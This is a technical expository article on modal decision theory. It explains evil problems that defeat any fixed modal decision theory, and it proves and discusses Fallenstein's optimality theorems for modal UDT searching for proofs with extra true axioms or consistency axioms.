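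Substituting the constant agent into Pⱼ gives a closed formula, Eᵢⱼ, which means "action i leads to outcome j". For any agent, GL then proves

Pⱼ(a) ↔ (a₁ ∧ E₁ⱼ) ∨ … ∨ (aₘ ∧ Eₘⱼ)

The problem is thus a table with one row for each action and one column for each outcome. An agent selects a row by acting, and the true entry in that row determines what it gets. For the problem P₁(a) = (a₁ ↔ ¬□⊥), the table is:

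| | Best outcome | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | ¬□⊥ | □⊥ |
| Action 2 | □⊥ | ¬□⊥ |

GL proves that each row has exactly one true entry. Since the entries have no variables, their truth values do not depend on which agent faces the problem. The best outcome any agent can get is the best one with a true entry in its column, and a procedure that always takes the corresponding action gets it without reasoning.

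So for each fair problem, some trivial procedure is unbeatable. The only difficulty for a single procedure that must handle all fair problems is finding out which entries are true. In Newcomb's problem the entries are just ⊤ and ⊥, but in the table above both true entries are ¬□⊥, which PA cannot prove.

Modal UDT with PA fails on this problem, as the toy theory did. Its choices at successive levels are 1, 2, 1, and then 2 forever. The only implication it finds a proof of is that action 2 leads to the worse outcome. It takes action 2 because of that proof, although action 1 would have led to the best outcome. A cleverer way of using proofs would not avoid this kind of failure, because drnickbone's argument applies to every decision theory.

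### A predictor that simulates somebody else

The table doesn't include the agent's name or its method of deciding, but its entries can depend on what another agent does. In drnickbone's first problem, the predictor announces that before the player came in, it simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the sealed box if the simulated agent took only that box, and left it empty if the simulated agent took both. The open box holds $1,000 either way.

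A follower of TDT reasons as in Newcomb's problem. Its choice must match the simulated agent's, so it takes only the sealed box and gets $1,000,000. Anyone who follows a different theory can work out that the simulated agent took only the sealed box, and that the million is therefore in it. They can then take both boxes and get $1,001,000. If the open box holds almost $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, they get almost twice as much as the follower of TDT. Yet the predictor fills the boxes the same way for every player, and each player's payoff depends only on which boxes it takes.

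Readers looked for a workaround. Suppose that Alice and Bob are two TDT programs that differ only in a comment in the source code, and that the predictor reveals that it simulated Alice. Bob can see that he is not the simulated program, so he can take both boxes while Alice takes one. drnickbone answered that each variant still does worse than the others on the problem that simulates it. The trick might also backfire, because programs that treat such small differences as important could stop cooperating with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Modal agents can't use the trick, since a comment does not change an agent's formulas.

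Another reader pointed out that the method works against any decision theory XDT. The predictor simulates an XDT agent and puts the prize where that agent is least likely to look. Given enough computing power, an agent that follows a different theory can run the same simulation and find the prize. It avoids an infinite regress because it is simulating an XDT agent, not itself.

In a similar problem from the same discussion, the predictor simulates whoever is playing and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulated player did not choose. No predictable player can win. Since every theory does equally badly, the problem is no evidence against a best theory. The argument against a best theory needs a predictor that simulates the same fixed theory for every player.

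### The formal construction

Fallenstein's version applies to any modal decision theory T, provided that there are at least two actions and two outcomes. It starts from a template with two slots, a for the agent that is actually deciding and b for the simulated one:

- F₁(a, b) = ¬(a ↔ b): the best outcome, if the two actions differ;
- F₂(a, b) = (a ↔ b): the second-best outcome, if they agree;
- Fⱼ(a, b) = ⊥ for any further outcomes.

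Fallenstein's published definition repeats the first formula in the second line. This must be a misprint, because the two formulas would then always have the same truth value, but a decision problem needs exactly one true outcome.

The second slot has to contain what T does on the finished problem. But the finished problem includes whatever goes into that slot, so the definition seems circular. The fixed-point theorem resolves this. Consider the equations

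Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(F(B, B))

in which B fills both slots. T is fully modalized, so on the right-hand side B occurs only inside boxes, and the equations have a solution in closed formulas B₁, …, Bₘ. The *evil problem* for T is then P(a) = F(a, B), with the second slot filled and the first left open.

P is a decision problem, because a and B either agree or differ, never both. It is also provably extensional, because a occurs only outside boxes. B may contain boxes, but it is closed, so none of them contains the agent.

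We still need to check that B is T's action on this problem. Putting B into the open slot gives P(B) = F(B, B), so the equations above become Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P(B)). These equations define what T does on P, and their solution is unique up to provable equivalence. T's action therefore agrees with B, and T gets the second-best outcome.

Other procedures get the best outcome. If T in fact takes action 1, then "always take action 2" does. Another procedure takes action 2 if B₁ is true and action 1 otherwise. GL proves that this procedure's action differs from T's, so GL also proves that it gets the best outcome.

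It follows that for every modal decision theory there is a provably extensional problem on which it does worse than some other modal decision theory, so none is best on all fair problems. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) raises a similarly general challenge outside the modal setting. Whether such problems count as fair is still disputed.

Since F₁(B, B) is a contradiction and F₂(B, B) is trivially true, the fixed-point equations reduce to Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(⊥, ⊤, ⊥, …). On its evil problem, T does whatever it would do if the second-best outcome were certain. For two actions and two outcomes, one can therefore find a theory's evil problem by substituting ⊥ and ⊤ into its definition.

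The toy theory takes action 1 if and only if PA proves that the best outcome will occur, so for this theory B₁ is □⊥. Its evil problem gives the best outcome to agents whose a₁ differs in truth value from □⊥. P₁(a) is therefore equivalent to a₁ ↔ ¬□⊥, which is the consistency problem again. A theory's evil problem need not look designed to defeat that theory, and it can defeat other theories too, as this one defeats modal UDT.

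### How modal UDT loses

Modal UDT also has its own evil problem. The version considered here searches for proofs in PA, has two actions and two outcomes, and tries action 1 first. On this problem, the agent's action always matches the simulated action, so at every level U₁ is false and U₂ is true.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □(A₁ → U₁) (then action 1) | true | false | false | false |
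| □(A₂ → U₁) (then action 2) | true | true | false | false |
| □(A₁ → U₂) (then action 1) | true | true | true | true |
| UDT's choice | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Action that would have won | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The tests have the same results as in the four-payoff version of Newcomb's problem, where UDT also could not get the top outcome. From level 2 on, the search moves to the second-best outcome and finds A₁ → U₂.

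UDT thus takes action 1 and gets the second-best outcome, while action 2 would have brought the best. Even the toy theory does better. At level 0 it takes action 1, as UDT does, and misses the best outcome, so from level 1 on it takes action 2. The simulated UDT agent settles on action 1, so the toy theory gets the best outcome. The toy theory has not worked out what UDT would do and wins only because it happens to act differently, so a win on an evil problem does not show that the winner reasons better.

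In the table form of this problem, the entry for action 2 and the best outcome is B₁. This formula is true but fails at level 1, so PA+2 proves it but PA and PA+1 do not, as in Newcomb's problem. A version of modal UDT that searches for proofs in PA+2 takes action 2 and wins. Adding axioms solves this problem but is not a general remedy, because the stronger version is a different decision theory with its own evil problem.

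A reader of *Problematic Problems for TDT* compared this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Adding an unprovable true sentence to the axioms of arithmetic gives a new system that has its own unprovable true sentence. Likewise, adding to a decision theory the instruction to do the right thing on its evil problem gives a new theory that has its own evil problem. The same reader noted one exception, an agent that has a halting oracle when the predictor has none, because the predictor could not simulate it. The modal definitions rule out this exception because the formulas of a decision problem may contain boxes, which give the world access to the same facts about provability as the agent.

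The suggestion by cousin_it, that a fair problem is one in which the agent can prove what its actions imply, does not clearly exclude evil problems either. If "what its actions imply" refers to the entries in the table, the evil problem is not fair to UDT, because PA cannot prove the entry that makes action 2 the winner. But the agent searches for proofs about its own action, and PA proves that this agent gets the second-best outcome, so PA proves both A₁ → U₂ and A₂ → U₂. On this reading, both actions provably lead to the same outcome, and UDT has made no mistake.

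### Choosing at random

All modal agents are deterministic, because each of their formulas has a fixed truth value. A reader objected to Fallenstein that an optimal decision theory might still exist if the agent chooses at random and the world cannot observe the randomness. The objection holds in the two-action evil problem. If T tosses a fair coin, the simulated toss is independent of the real one, so T gets the best outcome half the time. A rival does no better, since it cannot predict the simulated toss.

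Fallenstein answered that drnickbone's post already contained a version for this case. The player may take only one of ten numbered boxes. The predictor has determined how likely a TDT agent is to take each box and has put $1,000,000 in the least likely one, or in the lowest-numbered of these if several tie.

Hiding the result of the random choice no longer helps, because the predictor uses only the probabilities. The ten probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 10%, and a TDT agent has at most that chance of finding the money. It does best by taking each box with equal probability. The money is then in box 1, and the agent finds it one time in ten, for an average of $100,000. A follower of any other theory can work this out, take box 1, and get the million every time. With N boxes, the TDT agent's chance is at most 1/N, so it approaches zero as boxes are added.

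The rival's advantage depends on the rule for ties. One reader suggested making the predictor estimate the probabilities by running the simulation many times, so it could never detect an exact tie. If it then chose the box that came up least often in the sample, and the agent chose evenly, the money would land in a random box and no rival could do better than 10% either.

drnickbone had two replies. The predictor might prove that the probabilities are equal by analysing where the simulated program calls for random bits. This could be hard, since the program may call for more bits depending on the earlier ones, with no upper limit. Otherwise, the predictor could treat the boxes as tied if their frequencies showed no significant difference after, say, a billion runs. A TDT agent could perhaps exploit this tolerance by favouring box 1 very slightly, which would raise its chance a little above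 10%, while a rival that took box 1 would still be almost certain to win.

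## The first optimality theorem and its proof

No decision theory is best on all fair problems, although each fair problem has some procedure that is best on it. In November 2014 Fallenstein published a theorem that lies between these two facts:

For every provably extensional decision problem P, there is a true closed formula φ such that modal UDT searching for proofs in PA+φ gets the best outcome any agent can get on P.

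PA+φ is PA with φ as an extra axiom. PA+1 and PA+2 are the special cases where φ is ¬□⊥ and ¬□□⊥, respectively. "Any agent" means anything that can be substituted for P, including constant agents that do no reasoning and happen to take the right action.

### First the problem, then the axiom

Fallenstein's theorem is compatible with the argument from evil problems because the axiom in the theorem can depend on the problem. The argument takes a fixed theory and constructs a problem against it, which shows only that no single theory does well on every problem. In the same way, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

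Modal UDT with PA+φ is a different decision theory for each φ, so the theorem is about a family of theories. For every fair problem, some theory in the family does best on it, although every theory in the family also fails on some evil problem.

### Searching with an extra axiom

The box of GL stands for provability in PA, so it does not directly express provability in PA+φ. Fallenstein expresses this using the deduction theorem, which says that PA+φ proves ψ if and only if PA proves φ → ψ. The formula □(φ → ψ) therefore means that PA+φ proves ψ. This also works for any finite number of extra axioms that GL can express as closed formulas, since they can be joined with "and" into one formula.

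In the formula for modal UDT, each test □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) becomes

□(φ → (Aᵢ → Uⱼ))

and everything else stays the same. Since φ has no variables, the variables for the outcomes still occur only inside boxes, so the result is again a modal decision theory.

Adding φ as an axiom makes the proof search ignore the levels at which φ is false. The formula φ → ψ is true at those levels whatever ψ is, so □(φ → ψ) is true at level n exactly when ψ is true at every lower level where φ is true. If φ is true, the search ignores only finitely many levels.

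### The true table as an axiom

In the table of actions and outcomes that represents a fair problem, let Rᵢ be the true entry in row i, which states what action i in fact leads to. Fallenstein's axiom is the conjunction of these entries:

φ = R₁ ∧ R₂ ∧ … ∧ Rₘ

In the consistency problem, action 1 is best if PA is consistent, but modal UDT with PA wrongly takes action 2. Both true entries are ¬□⊥, so φ is also ¬□⊥, and PA+φ is PA+1.

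With φ, the search skips level 0, the only level at which ¬□⊥ is false, so at levels 0 and 1 it has no lower level to check. Every test therefore succeeds at those levels, and the agent takes action 1, which comes first. At level 1, PA counts as consistent, so action 1 brings the best outcome there. The test of A₁ → U₁ therefore succeeds at level 2 and, for the same reason, at every later level. The agent thus takes action 1 and gets the best outcome.

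### The proof

The proof starts from the best achievable outcome. Every agent takes exactly one action i and, because P is extensional, gets the outcome stated in Rᵢ, so no agent can do better than the best outcome that appears in R₁, …, Rₘ. Call this outcome r, and let k be the first action in the search order that leads to it.

We now show that PA+φ proves Aₖ → Uᵣ, where A is the strengthened agent and U is its outcome. Within PA+φ, if the agent takes action k, it takes no other action, so it agrees on every action with the constant agent for k. Agents that agree on every action get the same outcome on P. By φ, the constant agent for k gets r, so the strengthened agent does too. This argument does not depend on how the agent decides, so it is not circular, even though the agent is reasoning about itself. The search therefore stops at (r, k) or earlier.

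What remains is the danger that the search stops too early. Suppose that it stops at an earlier pair (j, i). Then the agent takes action i, and PA+φ proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ. Since φ is true and PA proves only truths, this implication is true, so the agent really gets outcome j. There are two cases:

- If j is better than r, the agent gets a better outcome than any agent can get.
- If j is r, then i leads to r and comes before k in the search order, although k is the first action that leads to r.

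Both are impossible, so the search stops at (r, k). The agent takes action k and gets the best outcome within reach.

The last step also proves that spurious implications never make the agent worse off, a proof cousin_it left to readers as "an easy exercise".

The proof uses only one entry of φ, Rₖ, so any other true closed formula that implies Rₖ would work as well. The result still holds if further true axioms are added to the agent's.

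The other entries matter for the older type of agent with an explicit chicken rule. That agent gives up if it finds no provable outcome for some action, so it needs a true entry for every row. With the full table, it finds exactly one outcome for each action and takes the action with the best outcome. According to a comment under *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein checked that the theorem should hold for this type of agent too.

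### What goes wrong without the assumptions

The theorem requires φ to be true; consistency with PA is not enough. Suppose the agent in the same consistency problem has the false axiom □⊥, which states that PA proves a contradiction. PA+□⊥ is consistent, because PA cannot refute □⊥ without proving its own consistency. In this system the agent proves that action 2 leads to the best outcome, which would be correct if PA were inconsistent. It therefore takes action 2 and gets the worse outcome. The second step of the proof still works, with the false table in place of the true one, but the last step fails because PA+□⊥ proves false statements.

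The proof uses extensionality twice. The first step, which works out what agents can get, only needs extensionality to be true. The second step takes place inside PA+φ, so PA itself has to prove that agents who take the same action get the same outcome. The theorem therefore requires *provable* extensionality.

Without fairness the theorem is false. Consider a problem that gives the best outcome exactly to agents that PA can prove take action 2:

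P₁(a) = □a₂,  P₂(a) = ¬□a₂

The agent that always takes action 2 gets the best outcome. Modal UDT tries action 1 first, and every test succeeds at level 0, so it takes action 1 there whatever φ is. □A₂ is then false at every later level, and the agent gets the worse outcome. No axiom can help, because the outcome depends on what PA proves about the agent, and the agent takes action 1 at level 0 under any axiom.

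PA must also prove that the agent takes exactly one action. Suppose that a problem has P₁(a) = a₁ ∧ ¬a₂, and that PA could not rule out the agent taking both actions. Then A₁ would not imply the best outcome, and the second step of the proof would fail. Modal UDT meets this condition automatically, since its search ends with the first test that succeeds.

### Repairing modal UDT's evil problem

Call modal UDT with PA the original agent. Its evil problem, which rewards agents for acting differently from it, has this table:

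| | Best outcome | Second-best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | the original agent takes action 2 | the original agent takes action 1 |
| Action 2 | the original agent takes action 1 | the original agent takes action 2 |

The original agent settles on action 1, so the true entry in each row is the formula "the original agent takes action 1", and φ is the same formula. It is false at level 1 and true at every other level.

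Now put the strengthened agent, UDT with PA+φ, into the same problem, and write C₁ and C₂ for its two actions.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ | true | false | true | true |
| □(φ → (C₁ → U₁)) (then action 1) | true | false | false | false |
| □(φ → (C₂ → U₁)) (then action 2) | true | true | true | true |
| Strengthened agent's choice | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
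| Original agent's choice | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Best outcome for the strengthened agent? | no | no | yes | yes |

At level 0 both agents take action 1, so C₁ → U₁ is false there and the first test fails from level 1 on. The strengthened agent then tests action 2. At level 1 the original agent also takes action 2, so action 2 does not win there. The original agent's own test of action 2 broke down at this level, but φ is false there, so the strengthened agent's search ignores it. At all later levels the strengthened agent gets the best outcome by taking action 2 while the original agent takes action 1.

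The axiom is weaker than it may look. PA+φ cannot prove that PA is consistent, because φ and □⊥ are both true at level 0. It also cannot prove that the strengthened agent takes action 2, because the agent takes action 1 at level 0. It proves only that action 2 leads to the best outcome if the agent takes it, which is all the search requires.

### The repaired agent has an evil problem too

The strengthened agent can never get the best outcome on its own evil problem. Its test of whether an action leads to that outcome therefore becomes a test of whether PA+φ proves that the agent does not take that action. We write D₁ and D₂ for its two actions on this problem.

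| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ | true | false | true | true |
| □(φ → ¬D₁) (then action 1) | true | false | false | false |
| □(φ → ¬D₂) (then action 2) | true | true | true | false |
| □(φ → (D₁ → U₂)) (then action 1) | true | true | true | true |
| Strengthened agent's choice | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The agent takes action 2 at level 1, but its search ignores that level, so it takes action 2 again at level 2. The test for action 2 fails from level 3 on, so the agent settles on action 1 and gets the second-best outcome, while the constant agent for action 2 gets the best.

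The original agent also loses on the new problem, but in a different way. Each of the four implications from an action to an outcome fails at one of the levels 0 to 3, so PA proves none of them. The agent therefore takes its default, action 1, and gets the second-best outcome. If its default were action 2, it would win by luck.

The theorem gives another repair, the axiom D₁, which states that the strengthened agent takes action 1 on its own evil problem. D₁ is false at levels 1 and 2 and true at all others, so it implies φ at every level. An agent with this axiom therefore does best on both evil problems. More generally, for any finite list of fair problems with the same numbers of actions and outcomes, we can join their true tables into a single axiom. Modal UDT with that axiom does best on every problem in the list, though it still has an evil problem of its own outside the list.

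### Does φ give the answer away?

The obvious objection is that the theorem is trivial. φ states what every action leads to, so anyone who can write it down can tell which action is best. An ordinary program can find φ by evaluating the entries of the table level by level. The same program could print the best action, and an agent that took that action would do as well as modal UDT without proving anything.

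In *Third-person counterfactuals* (2015), Fallenstein similarly concedes that a related result is "rather trivial". The result is that modal UDT does best when PA already settles what each of the agent's actions leads to.

The complaint would be decisive if the theorem claimed only that every fair problem has an unbeatable procedure, but the theorem also makes a claim about a particular way of using information. Some plausible ways of using information fail, such as the rule that takes a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill because of a spurious proof. In that problem φ adds no information, because PA already proves the true table.

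Changing the axiom would not fix the rule. With PA+φ, the agent's equation becomes *five* ↔ □(φ → *five*). The right-hand side is true at level 0, so *five* is true there. The right-hand side is then true at level 1, and by induction *five* is true at every level. The agent therefore takes the $5 whatever φ is. The theorem is false for this rule, even though the rule has access to exactly the same information as modal UDT.

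Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes another way to fail, in which the agent receives a proof from outside and follows it if it is a valid proof that some action is best. A malicious proof searcher can give this agent a valid but spurious proof. Modal UDT avoids this problem because it checks, in a fixed order, whether a proof of each implication exists, and nobody can choose which proof it sees.

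Extra axioms allow more proofs, including spurious ones, but they also change the agent that the proofs are about, so they don't necessarily make matters worse. The post *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* contains a problem in which they help. Action 2 yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

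This agent takes action 2 and gets 5. At level 0 it takes action 1, but □⊥ is true there and the payoff is 0, so its test fails at every later level. A₁ is therefore equivalent to □⊥, and PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. This seems to justify refusing action 1, even though the agent could have had 10.

The true table of this problem again reduces to ¬□⊥. If the agent searches for proofs in PA+1, it ignores level 0, and its test succeeds at every level. It takes action 1 and gets 10. PA can no longer prove that action 1 yields 0, because this is false for the new agent.

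The reply to the complaint is somewhat convincing, because the last step of the proof shows that no true axiom, however strong, can make modal UDT lose by acting on a spurious proof. Whoever supplies the axiom only has to ensure that it is true of the world, without predicting how the agent will use it.

The theorem still doesn't help an agent that doesn't know which true axiom it needs. A comment under *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proposes replacing φ with a plain consistency axiom. This weakens the objection further, because such an axiom doesn't mention the decision problem.

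### Two days in 2014, and proofs of limited length

Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher, visited MIRI for two days in 2014 and proved the first version of the theorem with Fallenstein and Soares. It was about programs that can actually run, specifically agents that search for proofs up to a fixed length.

According to *Third-person counterfactuals*, they spent part of the first morning considering what to compare an agent's result with. One can ask whether another agent in its place would have done better, or whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently. They chose to compare different agents because this seemed easier to reason about, and they were surprised to find a proof soon afterward. Fallenstein adds that the question about the same agent seems to be the one we really care about.

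In a comment under cousin_it's post, Fallenstein called the modal definitions a "stepping stone" to the more complicated ones for proofs of bounded length. The modal version came out first, with a promise to publish the bounded version separately.

Much of the modal proof should carry over to a proof search with a length limit. Such a search still finds only true implications if the axioms are true, so the last step needs no change. The second step needs a proof of Aₖ → Uᵣ that fits within the limit. That proof uses only φ, extensionality and the fact that the agent takes exactly one action, so it should be fairly short. But the agent's program contains the limit as a number, which any proof about the program has to include. Raising the limit therefore lengthens the proof a little, and a full theorem requires showing that the limit grows faster than the proof.

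When the agent's proof search has a length limit, some statements that were unprovable become provable, but only with very long proofs. A bounded search always ends, so PA can prove what the agent does by tracing its program step by step. *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* applies this to the world where the payoff is 10, 5 or 0. The proof that action 1 yields 0 remains short. PA also proves that action 1 yields 10, because the agent does not take action 1, but any proof of this must be longer than the limit, since the agent would otherwise find it and take action 1.

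This suggests a way to solve a bounded agent's evil problem without a new axiom. A second agent with a much higher limit can prove what the first agent does by tracing its search to the end, and then take the other action.

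## Doing at least as well as any given rival

Paul Christiano, one of Barasz's coauthors, objected that an agent that wins an evil problem by tracing another agent's search to the end has thought for longer, which doesn't make it better at deciding. In the same comment where he suggested to Fallenstein that an agent might escape evil problems by choosing at random, he proposed a weaker standard than being best on every fair problem. Under this standard, an agent with a good decision theory should do at least as well as any given rival on any fair problem, if it is told what that rival would choose. Christiano expected UDT to meet this standard, and essentially no other theory to. The exchange that followed appears under Fallenstein's forum name in *All of Benya_Fallenstein's Comments + Replies*.

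### Thinking longer and choosing better

Fallenstein answered with drnickbone's numbered boxes, where the predictor puts the money in the box that one particular theory is least likely to take. Christiano replied that this setup "plays a computational trick". In his example, a follower of causal decision theory competes with a UDT agent, and the predictor has simulated the UDT agent. To find the money, the causal agent must work out what the UDT agent does, which means thinking for strictly longer. The problem amounts to a calculation that is slightly too hard for the UDT agent, while its rival may calculate for as long as it likes. The rival can therefore win by thinking for longer, without being any wiser. A UDT agent that is told which box the rival takes can take the same box and do equally well.

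This diagnosis fits rivals that win by calculating, but not those that win without calculating anything. For example, the constant agent that always takes action 2 beats modal UDT on UDT's evil problem. Telling UDT what this rival chooses would not help, because PA already proves that the rival takes action 2. UDT has no proof that action 2 wins, and the rival's choice is no evidence that it does, because the rival never considers the outcomes.

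Christiano asked whether any problem violates even the weaker standard and described a candidate, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor simulates a UDT agent who has been told that the causal agent takes both boxes. The probability that the sealed box contains $1,000,000 equals the probability that this simulated agent takes only the sealed box. The real UDT agent has been told the same thing, so it can expect to make the same choice as the simulated one. It takes only the sealed box and gets $1,000,000. The causal agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, so UDT does worse than its rival even though it knows what its rival chooses.

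The candidate problem also settled Christiano's question of whether evil problems depend on sudden jumps, like those in the numbered boxes, where a tiny change in UDT's probabilities can move the money from one box to another. In the candidate problem, the chance of a million varies smoothly with UDT's probability of taking one box, and UDT still loses.

A modal version shows that the missing information is the rival's payoff. Let B be the simulated agent, modal UDT with PA, and let the rival be the constant agent that takes both boxes. When UDT plays, its choice matches B's, so the search goes exactly as in the four-payoff version of Newcomb's problem. PA proves that the rival takes both boxes, but the rival's payoff depends on B. Because B takes both boxes at level 1, neither PA nor PA+1 can prove that the rival gets $1,001,000.

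### The theorem and its proof

In *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein proves a version of Christiano's proposal that requires both pieces of information:

Let P be a provably extensional decision problem and T any modal decision theory. If φ is a true closed formula, and PA+φ proves that T takes action k on P and gets outcome r, then modal UDT searching for proofs in PA+φ gets outcome r or a better one on P.

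Such a φ always exists, because "T takes action k on P and gets outcome r" is itself a closed formula.

For the proof, let A be the UDT agent and U its outcome. We first work inside PA+φ. T takes action k, so T agrees on every action with the constant agent for k. By extensionality, the two get the same outcome, which is r. If A takes action k, then A also agrees with the constant agent, so A gets r as well. PA+φ therefore proves Aₖ → Uᵣ.

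The search therefore stops at the pair (r, k) or an earlier one. As in the first optimality theorem, the agent actually gets the outcome at which its search stops, and this outcome is r or better.

The proof of the first optimality theorem also had to show that the search does not stop too early. Here an early stop is harmless, because it can only bring a result at least as good as the rival's. The agent may well do better than the rival. One such rival is the rule that refuses a $10 bill because of a spurious proof. PA proves that this rule takes the $5 bill and gets $5, so the theorem guarantees modal UDT at least $5 without any extra axiom, and UDT in fact takes the $10.

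The first theorem is a special case of this one. Let T be the constant agent for an action that leads to the best achievable outcome. PA proves which action T takes, and the true table of the problem gives the resulting outcome. But the new theorem also applies when nobody knows which action is best. Information about one mediocre rival is enough to guarantee a result at least as good as that rival's.

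In UDT's evil problem, two rivals beat modal UDT with PA, which shows that PA must prove both which action a rival takes and that the rival gets the best outcome. The first rival always takes action 2, and PA proves this, but not that the rival gets the best outcome. The second takes action 2 if the simulated agent takes action 1, and otherwise takes action 1. PA proves that this rival gets the best outcome, because its action always differs from the simulated agent's, but PA cannot prove which action it takes.

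The theorem can also fail if P is not fair. An example is the earlier problem that gives the best outcome exactly to agents that PA can prove take action 2. PA proves that the constant agent for action 2 takes that action and gets the best outcome, so UDT has all the information the theorem requires. UDT still gets the worse outcome if it tries action 1 first, because its proofs about the constant agent do not carry over to itself.

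### Every closed formula is settled by some PA+n

So far, φ has depended on both the problem and the rival. According to a comment under Fallenstein's post, Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff, another coauthor of the Prisoner's Dilemma paper, found that a strong enough consistency axiom can always replace φ.

Barasz and colleagues define each PA+n by adding the axiom that the previous system is consistent, which in GL is ¬□ⁿ⊥. For example, PA+1 is inconsistent exactly if PA refutes its extra axiom ¬□⊥, meaning that PA proves □⊥. The consistency of PA+1 is therefore ¬□□⊥. All these axioms are true if PA proves only truths.

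The simplification relies on the fact that for every closed formula, some PA+n proves either the formula or its negation. The comment says "every modal formula", but this has to mean closed formulas, since no consistency axiom settles a bare variable p. The comment at first called this fact an unpublished folk theorem, but a later note says the proof is in Boolos, whose book *The Logic of Provability* is a standard reference on GL.

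Levels give a short proof. PA+n proves exactly those closed formulas that are true from level n on, so we only need to show that a closed formula whose boxes nest d deep has a constant truth value from level d on. We use induction on d. A closed formula without boxes has the same value at every level. If ψ is constant from level d on and fails anywhere, it fails at some level from 0 to d, so □ψ is constant from level d+1 on. Combining formulas with connectives preserves constancy from a given level on.

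PA+d therefore settles every closed formula of depth d. In general, no smaller number is enough. The formula □ᵈ⊥ has depth d, and it is true at level d−1 but false from level d on, so PA+(d−1) does not settle it.

### How strong the axiom has to be

This applies to a fair problem P because each entry in its table comes from substituting a constant agent into one of P's formulas, which replaces variables with ⊤ and ⊥ and adds no boxes. If the boxes in P nest at most d deep, PA+d proves every true entry in the table. By the first optimality theorem, modal UDT with PA+d then gets the best outcome any agent can get on P.

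The same d works against all rivals, even those whose formulas nest □ more deeply than P's, because none can beat the best entry in the table. A single agent with PA+d also does best on every fair problem of depth d or less. The formulas for Newcomb's problem contain no □, so PA is enough. The consistency problem, P₁(a) = (a₁ ↔ ¬□⊥), has depth 1 and needs PA+1.

For evil problems the depth is less obvious, because the construction gives the simulated agent's choice as the solution of an equation, and the equation doesn't directly show the depth of its solution. Counting boxes gives an upper bound. Suppose N different subformulas on the right-hand sides of the equations begin with a box. All of them are true at level 0, and each can change only once, from true to false. If none of them changes from one level to the next, the agent's choice doesn't change either, so every later level repeats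 the same values. The changes therefore happen at successive levels from the start, and the solution is constant from level N on at the latest. PA+N then proves what the simulated agent does.

For modal UDT with two actions and two outcomes, N is at most 4, because the search has four tests. On its evil problem, the two tests for the second-best outcome never fail, so only two boxes change. This matches the earlier table, where the simulated agent's choice is constant from level 2 on.

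### PA+1 and PA+2 on the evil problem

The theorem thus guarantees that UDT with PA+2 gets the best outcome on this problem. It doesn't guarantee this for UDT with PA+1, because PA+1 cannot prove that action 2 leads to the best outcome. PA+1 therefore cannot prove that any given rival both takes action 2 and gets the best outcome.

To find out whether PA+1 still wins, we calculate its choices. An agent with PA+n ignores all levels below n, so at levels 0 to n every test succeeds and the agent takes the first action it tries. The simulated agent is always the original one, which uses PA and tries action 1 first. An agent gets the best outcome at the levels where its choice differs from the top row.

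| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated agent | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PA+1, action 1 first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PA+1, action 2 first | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| PA+2, action 1 first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PA+2, action 2 first | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The agent wins if it uses PA+1 and tests action 1 first. It takes action 1 at level 2 and misses the best outcome there, so its test of action 1 fails from level 3 on. Its test of action 2 succeeds. The implication "if I take action 2, I get the best outcome" is true at level 1, even though action 2 would not have won there, because the agent takes action 1. From level 3 on, the implication is true because the agent takes action 2 and wins. The condition in the theorem is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

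PA+1 wins here only because of the order of the actions. If the agent tries action 2 first, it takes action 2 at level 1. The simulated agent does the same there, so the agent's test of whether action 2 leads to the best outcome fails from then on. At level 2 it takes action 1, and the test of whether action 1 leads to the best outcome fails too. The agent then moves on to the second-best outcome. At level 3 it tests whether action 2 leads to that outcome, finds that it does at the levels checked so far, and takes action 2. But at level 3 action 2 leads to the best outcome, so this test also fails. The agent ends up taking action 1 and gets the second-best outcome.

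PA+2 ignores level 1 and wins in either order of trying its actions. An agent that meets the theorem's condition gets the guaranteed result regardless of that order, while an agent that doesn't meet it may win only because of the order it happens to use.

### Who chooses n?

Whoever supplies the consistency axiom needs to know how deeply the problem's formulas nest, but not which action is best. If the problem is fair, choosing too large an n also does no harm in the ideal setting, because PA+n proves everything that PA with a weaker consistency axiom proves, and all its axioms are still true.

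But n has to be chosen after the problem. Consider modal UDT with PA+n, two actions, two outcomes and action 1 first. On its own evil problem, the agent takes action 1 at levels 0 to n, action 2 at level n+1, and action 1 from level n+2 on. PA+(n+2) proves that the agent settles on action 1, but PA+n and PA+(n+1) do not. Anyone who knows n can therefore construct a fair problem for which PA+n is slightly too weak, although a large enough n can always be chosen once the problem is known.

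An ordinary program could choose n itself by reading the problem's formulas and counting how deeply the boxes nest, then run the search with that n. This program would do best on every fair modal problem, which seems to contradict the theorem about evil problems. The comment on consistency axioms does not discuss this case, but the definitions are enough to resolve it.

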